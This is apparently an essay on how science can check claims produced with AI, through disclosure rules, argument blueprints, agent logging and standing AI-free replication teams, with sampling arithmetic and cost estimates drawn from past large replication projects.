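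The Leiden Declaration states that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. This principle would be useful well beyond mathematics, and compliance is easy to observe because outsiders can see whether public tools are enough to follow the argument. In protein science, a prediction from Isomorphic Labs' private system would fail this standard until somebody published a measurement that supported it. A public AI model would pass, so the principle removes one obstacle to checking without excluding AI.

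The declaration also says that results should have specific authors who take responsibility for them. OpenAI has objected to part of this. *Quick clarification on authorship*, on the blog siliconreckoner, quotes a statement in which the company says that claiming human authorship for a proof made entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was made. That seems right as a matter of credit, but somebody still has to answer for mistakes. Lean can verify a formal proof with no human author, as long as people check the formal statement. It can't verify an experimental result, so a person would need to take responsibility for that result even without claiming to have discovered it.

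The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) cover all fields but are not binding. They tell researchers to consider whether AI is the best tool for a task, protect confidential material and disclose their use of AI. Researchers and their institutions remain accountable for the results. The October edition adds guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and the assessment of grant proposals. HU Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, which covers an edition from earlier in 2026, reports that researchers should verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries. A university could spot-check this by asking for the passage that supports a claim, but it couldn't tell whether the researcher had found the passage before submitting the paper or after the request.

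Shah's *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* asks institutions to commit to human-led research and funders to value the process as well as the results. The aim is reasonable, but the proposal gives nobody a specific duty that others could check.

### Making claims cheaper to check

Other researchers would rather speed up checking than reserve tasks for people. *From prohibition to integration* proposes that every journal begin assessing papers with a standardised check by a language model, so that reviewers can focus on originality and significance. Imperial College London recommends automated checks wherever possible, along with better benchmarks, closer links to established theory and human oversight where scientific judgement matters. A journal that runs the check itself can easily confirm that it was done. But authors could run a similar model before submitting and revise the paper until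 it passed, and the check would miss any error that both the authors' AI and the journal's AI make.

Ma, who proposed the "blueprints" of scientific arguments described under literature reviews, argues that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged many people from producing unreliable ones. AI has removed much of that work without making papers as easy to check as they are to write. Ma doubts that better AI alone would restore the balance. Businesses that sell fake papers can keep using cheap, unreliable models, and a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while somebody still has to check each one separately.

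A blueprint shifts some of the work back to the author, who has to draw a diagram of the claims and evidence. A reviewer who doubts a claim attaches an objection to that part of the diagram, and the author has to answer it or change the claim's status. Software applies about a dozen simple rules, such as warning when a claim marked as supported has no evidence leading to it. The software can't assess the quality of the evidence, so the reviewer still has to judge that.

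Blueprints save effort overall only if enough people check the paper. If a blueprint takes the author 20 hours to make and saves each careful reader four hours, it takes five such readers to make up the time. Important findings have that many, but most papers probably don't. Ma has built a prototype and acknowledges that nobody has yet fully tested whether blueprints reduce the work of checking. Ma also expects AI agents to do much of the work of making them. A model would then be selecting the evidence readers see, so they would still need to go back to the data to check the paper without AI.

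*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* asks for better records. Research software would automatically log every instruction to an AI agent, every output and every decision. Papers would give the model's version and settings and name the person responsible for verifying each of its contributions. Developers would keep old versions available so that others could repeat the work. Reviewers would then divide their attention among three levels:

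- automated checks of consistency, format and basic statistics for everything
- human inspection of random samples and of anything the automated checks flag
- full human review of claims where a mistake would be serious

Agents would also have to stop for human approval at set points, for instance before moving from exploring ideas to testing one.

The paper argues for urgency by extrapolating from a finding by the nonprofit evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Five years would bring roughly 8 to 15 doublings, so the gap between what AI produces and what people can check might grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000. This is a very loose estimate, because an agent that can work on longer tasks doesn't necessarily make proportionally more claims. The prediction that the gap will grow is more convincing than the estimate of how much, since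 scientists already report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

Automatic logs are easier to verify than authors' disclosures, and they could expose problems such as the selectively chosen datasets that Luo and colleagues found in automated research. But they can't record a conversation with a chatbot on somebody's phone. The paper concedes that logging costs money, raises privacy problems and could favour rich institutions. It doesn't propose leaving the checking to AI, because it holds that a chain of AI systems checking one another has to end in human judgement.

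In Newsday, the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini argues that science doesn't need autonomous AI researchers and that developers should instead build AI that verifies people's work. This would provide two different kinds of check on each finding, because people would produce the evidence and AI would look for their mistakes. But the proposal gives up the speed of automated research, and it doesn't help with the claims made with AI that science already relies on, such as hundreds of millions of predicted protein structures.

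### Laboratories and data kept free of AI

None of these proposals includes a reserve laboratory that stays able to test findings without machine learning, or permanent replication teams that work without AI. There seem to be very few explicit proposals of this kind anywhere. Existing schemes are similar but have other purposes.

Some funders pay for replication. In 2016, for example, the Dutch research council NWO set aside €3 million for repeating important studies. Such programmes began because too many published results were failing to replicate, and they don't generally require the new work to be done without AI. In the 2024 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, 33 teams spent a day trying to reproduce results without AI, but only as a comparison group.

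Protected data have attracted a little more interest. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website that lists collections of text, images and code from before generative AI became common. The site is named after low-background steel, which manufacturers made before the first nuclear explosions added traces of radioactivity to the air. Physicists sought this steel for sensitive radiation detectors. The comparison suits text well, but researchers can't use old text to test a new claim about a protein or a drug.

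For new claims, archives would need to keep measurements as they were before any trained model processed them. Some already keep part of these data. Since 2008 the Protein Data Bank has required crystallographers to deposit their measured diffraction data along with their structures. But depositing the original pictures behind a cryo-EM map is usually optional, so for many maps outsiders can't get the data from before software picked out the molecules. An archive could close this gap by requiring the original pictures and asking depositors to list every later step that used a trained model.

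An existing replication programme could also become a reserve of people who can check findings without AI. It would need an inventory of which instruments and programs contain machine learning, since scientists may not know. Its staff would have to repeat real findings every year and train successors, because storing equipment doesn't preserve tacit knowledge. The organisers could insert known errors into the work and measure how many the team catches. Otherwise, the staff of an AI-free laboratory might get worse at checking for years without anyone noticing.

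### Whether anyone can enforce a rule against AI

A ban on scientists using AI in private would be almost impossible to enforce. Even in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter or more of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Disclosure rules have not worked well either. He and Bu (2026), cited by Branas and Levine, found that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the growth of AI-assisted writing. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI.

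Heidari and Mohseni accept this objection. They keep firm rules about AI for courses, examinations and supervised training, where others can see what people do. Where nobody can observe the process, they offer advice and test the person instead. Asking students to analyse unfamiliar data in an examination room shows whether they have the skill that science needs, whether they relied on AI all year or avoided it.

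However, testing people can't show that a particular finding was checked without AI. A crystallographer may pass every examination and still let a model interpret a density map. Showing that no AI was used requires supervising the check itself, for example in a room with approved instruments and computers that have no internet connection. This would be impractical for all of science but feasible for a small number of important replications. The objection therefore rules out a general ban, but not a reserve team.

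### Whether less accurate people are worth having

The other objection is that if AI is more accurate, human replicators will often be the ones who are wrong. The earlier example of repeated checks showed that an independent checker can catch errors that better checkers miss, but it left out false alarms. Suppose AI systems have approved 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A human team tests them all, catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. A second team then retests everything the first rejected, with the same accuracy and independent mistakes.

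| Claims | Number | Wrong | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims approved by AI | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Accepted by the first team | 886 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Rejected by the first team | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| Rejected by both teams | about 23 | about 13 | 57% |

People can help find an AI's errors even when they are less accurate than the AI. When the first team rejects a claim, the AI is still right 86% of the time, so one failed replication is not enough reason to withdraw a finding. But the rejection makes an error seven times as likely as before, which is a good reason to check again. A second rejection makes the claim more likely wrong than right.

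This depends on the replicators being reasonably good. In the 2024 experiment, teams without AI probably caught only about 22% of the known coding errors in a day. If replicators caught false claims at that rate, with the same rate of false alarms, only 4% of the claims they rejected would actually be wrong, hardly more than the 2% among all the claims. Repeating a measurement may well be easier than spotting a mistake in somebody else's code, so replicators could do much better than this. But the low figure illustrates why a check by people who are out of practice is of little use. A reserve team would have to publish its error rates so that others could tell how seriously to take its disagreements with AI.

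## Which findings to check by hand, and at what cost

A team that works without AI can test only a small number of findings a year, so its funder has to decide which ones. The funder could pick the most important, pick at random, or do some of both.

### Picking the most important findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose a priority rule for findings that AI has verified but nobody yet understands. Work should start with findings that meet any of three criteria:

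- being wrong about them would be costly or hard to reverse
- many other findings depend on them
- they bear on which questions matter or what people should do

They wrote the rule mainly for explaining such findings, but they also want funders to follow it when paying for replication. It can also be used for checks by hand, where a key finding is one that clearly meets at least one of the criteria. The table applies the criteria to four examples, the last three of them invented.

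| Finding | Costly or irreversible if wrong? | Do many findings depend on it? | Does it bear on human choices? | Check without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's confidence scores show which parts of a prediction to trust | Usually not | Very many | Hardly | Measure new structures, including their phases |
| A partly learned climate model projects the rainfall that a city's flood barrier must withstand | Yes, the barrier will stand for decades | Few | Yes | Run a physical model without learned parts, and compare both models with past rain gauge readings |
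| A language model classifies a million job adverts, and researchers conclude that employers discriminate by age | Somewhat, though a law can be amended | Some | Yes | People read a random sample of the adverts |
| A review screened by AI finds that a drug prevents deaths after heart attacks | Yes, patients could die | Some, including treatment guidelines | Yes | People screen the records again and search trial registries |

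Almost anyone would put the heart drug near the top of the list, but different criteria put the other three in different orders, and the rule doesn't rank the criteria. A funder who cares most about irreversible harm would start with the flood barrier, while one who cares most about dependence would start with the confidence scores.

One way to decide which findings to check first is to ask how soon ordinary work would reveal a mistake. A chemist who designs a molecule for a wrongly predicted protein pocket will probably find out within months that it doesn't bind. A city may not learn that its flood barrier is too low until the city floods. This is a reason to check the barrier's height first, even though far fewer findings depend on it.

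It also matters how much doubt a check would remove and how long it would take. Nobody can measure the rainfall of 2080, so even a careful check of the barrier leaves a lot of doubt. In contrast, one person could read 1,000 job adverts in about 33 hours, at two minutes each, and get a good estimate of how often the model misclassified them. It would make sense to do that check early simply because it takes so little time.

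### Drawing findings at random

Checking the most important findings doesn't show how common errors are among the rest, but checking a random sample does. Suppose that a share *p* of the claims are wrong and that the check catches a share *d* of the errors. The chance that *n* checks catch no errors at all is

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of claims people need to check to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

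| Claims that are wrong | Errors that the check catches | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | Four-fifths | 74 |
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Four-fifths | 373 |

The fewer errors a check catches, the more claims a team has to check to find one. In the 2024 experiment on data analysis, teams without AI probably caught about 22% of the known coding errors. If 5% of claims were wrong, a team with that catch rate would need to check 271 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

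A sample of 59 claims works about as well for a collection of 200 million as for one of ten thousand. If all 59 pass a perfect check, the error rate is probably below 5%. If three fail, the best estimate is 5%, but anything from about 1% to 14% is plausible. Neither result shows which unchecked claims are wrong.

A sample also stops being random if the difficult cases drop out. SCORE, a programme that tested claims in the social and behavioural sciences, drew its papers at random. But *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replication could go ahead only if researchers with the right skills, time and money were available. Of 1,500 eligible papers, researchers started replicating 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the finished ones. An AI-free programme should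 therefore report the claims it couldn't check as unknown, instead of quietly replacing them with easier ones.

Targeted checks work better than random ones when a few errors would cause most of the harm, as with the two large trials lost in the hospital drug example, or when people can tell which claims are doubtful. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of people forecast SCORE's replication results with 76% and 78% accuracy at best. Suppose forecasters are 76% accurate for both right and wrong claims, and 5% of the claims are wrong. About 14% of the claims they doubt will then be wrong, so checking 20 of those gives the same 95% chance of including an error as checking 59 at random. However, a targeted sample can't be used to estimate how common errors are overall.

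SCORE also tried three automated forecasting methods, and none was consistently effective. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Zimmer (2026) that the AI was picking up some signal but would need to be much more accurate to be used on its own. The programme began in 2019, so current models may do better.

### What large replication projects cost and found

Three large projects have repeated published studies. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments from influential papers. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated experiments on cells and rodents from a random sample of Brazilian life science articles. SCORE repeated studies from fields such as economics, psychology and education, using either new data or existing data that the original researchers hadn't used.

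| | Cancer biology | Brazil | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2013–2020 | About 2018–2025 | 2019–2026 |
| Planned or started | 193 experiments from 53 papers | 60 experiments, each in three laboratories | 198 papers |
| Completed | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 47 experiments with at least one valid replication | 164 papers |
| Money | $1.5 million, without project staff | About $208,000 | $6.8 million award, which also paid for other work |
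| Success rate | 40% of positive effects, 80% of null effects | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion | 49% of papers |

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, by Errington, Denis and colleagues, gives the cancer project's costs. *What have we learned?*, by Rodgers and Collings (2021), gives its success rates, counting a replication as successful if it met at least three of five criteria. The median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. SCORE's effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

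These failures don't show that half of published science is wrong. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original study in a way nobody noticed. SCORE's success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 measures they used. A successful replication doesn't prove a finding either, because both studies may share a design flaw.

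Much of the cost came from working out what the original researchers had done. Errington and colleagues couldn't plan any of the 193 experiments from the published papers alone, and for 68% of them they couldn't get the original data. In one case, the original researchers agreed to share a piece of DNA, but after more than a year the universities still hadn't finished the paperwork, so the team had to remake the DNA. In another case, the mice didn't develop the tumours that the experiment needed. The average replication took 197 weeks from choosing the paper to acceptance for publication. The cost per paper rose from a planned $25,000 to $52,574.

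The Brazilian project was much cheaper, at about $4,400 for each experiment with a valid replication. It used three common laboratory methods, and the participating laboratories probably already had most of the staff and equipment. But the organisers rejected almost a third of the completed replications for problems such as departures from the protocol. They say in eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* that most academic laboratories aren't used to testing findings under fixed rules and that "we cannot just summon this from scratch". They recommend building permanent teams for this work, and their reasoning is also the best argument for a standing AI-free programme.

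SCORE's tests of existing data took less work, but other people often couldn't do them because data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers reran the analysis for 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54% of them. The figure was 77% for papers that had shared both data and code. In another test, at least five analysts independently chose how to analyse the data from each of 100 papers. About a third of their results closely matched the original, although 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion. According to the Center for Open Science, the measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A successful rerun is therefore a poor substitute for a replication with new data.

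Together, the three projects completed replications of about 260 experiments or papers in 13 years. Many smaller teams also replicate studies, but Zimmer puts the world's output at over 10 million studies and other publications a year. The papers in SCORE and the cancer project date from 2018 or earlier, so people were already checking very little of the literature before language models became common.

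### A rough budget for an AI-free programme

Suppose a standing programme tests 100 AI-mediated claims a year. It draws 74 of them at random and tests each in one laboratory. The other 26 are key findings. Because a single failure proves little, it tests each of these in two laboratories, which brings the total to 126 checks a year.

| Cost of one check | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | The cancer project's $30,500 per completed experiment, raised for higher prices | $50,000 |
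| Staff | Half a year of one person's time to plan, supervise and report it, at $150,000 a year | $75,000 |
| Training and upkeep | A fifth of the other costs, to train successors, keep instruments free of machine learning and test the teams with planted errors | $25,000 |
| Total | | $150,000 |

The programme would then cost about $19 million a year (126 × $150,000) and employ about 63 people besides the laboratories' own staff. The $30,500 is the cancer project's total spending on experiments divided by the 50 it completed, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. The figures for staff time and upkeep are guesses. If all the costs were half or double these amounts, the total would be about $9 million or $38 million.

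The budget uses the cost of a laboratory experiment for every check. Repeating the screening for a review or recomputing a dataset would usually cost less. Repeating a large clinical trial would cost far more, so for most medical findings the programme could afford only to re-analyse patient records and repeat the literature search. The random sample would give a single error rate for all fields combined. Separate samples of 74 each for protein science, climate, social data and medicine would raise the cost to about $52 million, though the programme could instead sample one field each year.

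Nineteen million dollars is about 0.04% of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH (2026) recognises that academic culture and the cost of large enough studies discourage replication. It has begun paying for some replications, but the Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* warns that an earlier scheme's limit of $50,000 per study could be too low. That scheme also seemed to be open only to scientists who wanted their own work replicated. NIH has since planned several replication centres and a coordinating centre to organise peer review of proposed projects. An AI-free programme could use the same structure.

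Keeping such a programme going may be harder than starting it. Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, told Zimmer that replicating key ideas would work only with expensive, long-term government commitments. Such commitments matter even more for a programme that has to keep rare skills in use, since a few years without funding could scatter the people who have them.

### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

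The main objection to such a programme is its opportunity cost. The same $19 million could pay for roughly 30 typical NIH research grants for a year, and one of them might lead to a new treatment. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, says in Axios' *New friction surfaces over replicating research* (2025) that he would replicate every study "in a world of endless resources", but that replication is expensive and takes resources from other work.

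AI could also carry out many more replications for the same money. SAI estimated a median cost of $8,900 to rerun a machine-learning paper, so $19 million would pay for about 2,100 reruns. The gain would be smaller for laboratory experiments, which would still need cells, chemicals and instruments. Even if AI replaced all the programme's own staff and training, the money would cover only about 380 experiments instead of 126, unless robots also reduced laboratory costs.

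Heidari and Mohseni answer a similar objection about the cost of understanding by noting that people can use a verified finding before anyone can explain it. People can likewise check a finding by hand after it is in use, so the check needn't delay anything. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that understanding still has a cost, because money spent on existing results is not available for new ones.

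A better reply is that some checks pay for themselves. The Institute for Progress describes the value of replication as moving people's beliefs closer to the truth, so that they rely on sound findings and stop using unsound ones. Errington and colleagues suggest that the cost of a replication may be modest compared with the money that other scientists waste by building on a false result. A simple rule is to check a finding if

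*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the finding is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss that people would then avoid, and *C* is the cost of the check. Take a check that costs $150,000 and catches 80% of errors. If the finding has a 25% chance of being wrong, the check is worthwhile when more than $750,000 is at stake. If the chance is only 2%, the stakes have to exceed about $9.4 million. (This leaves out the cost of investigating false alarms.)

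Developing a drug costs far more than $9.4 million, so a company that bases a drug on one predicted structure should measure that structure even if the predictor is very reliable. A structure that supports a single student's thesis isn't worth the same expense. Most individual findings therefore aren't worth checking by hand, and fewer will be as AI gets more accurate. A finding is still worth checking if people are about to spend a lot of money relying on it, or if a mistake could kill people, unless something else would reveal the mistake first.

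Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, which the random sample provides. AI-run replications don't remove the need for this sample, because no number of them can reveal the errors they all share. If the aim is only to catch as many errors as possible, most of the money should go to AI-run replications. People could then check a random sample of the claims that AI has confirmed, so that any error they found would be one the AI had missed.

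Finding such errors could take several years. If 2% of the confirmed claims were wrong and human checks caught 80% of errors, a 95% chance of catching at least one would require 186 checks, or about two and a half years of the programme's random sampling. If three years of sampling (222 claims) turned up no errors, the true rate would probably be below 1.7%. The case for spending the money elsewhere would then be stronger, and the programme could sample less often. It would still need to check enough key findings to keep its teams in practice.
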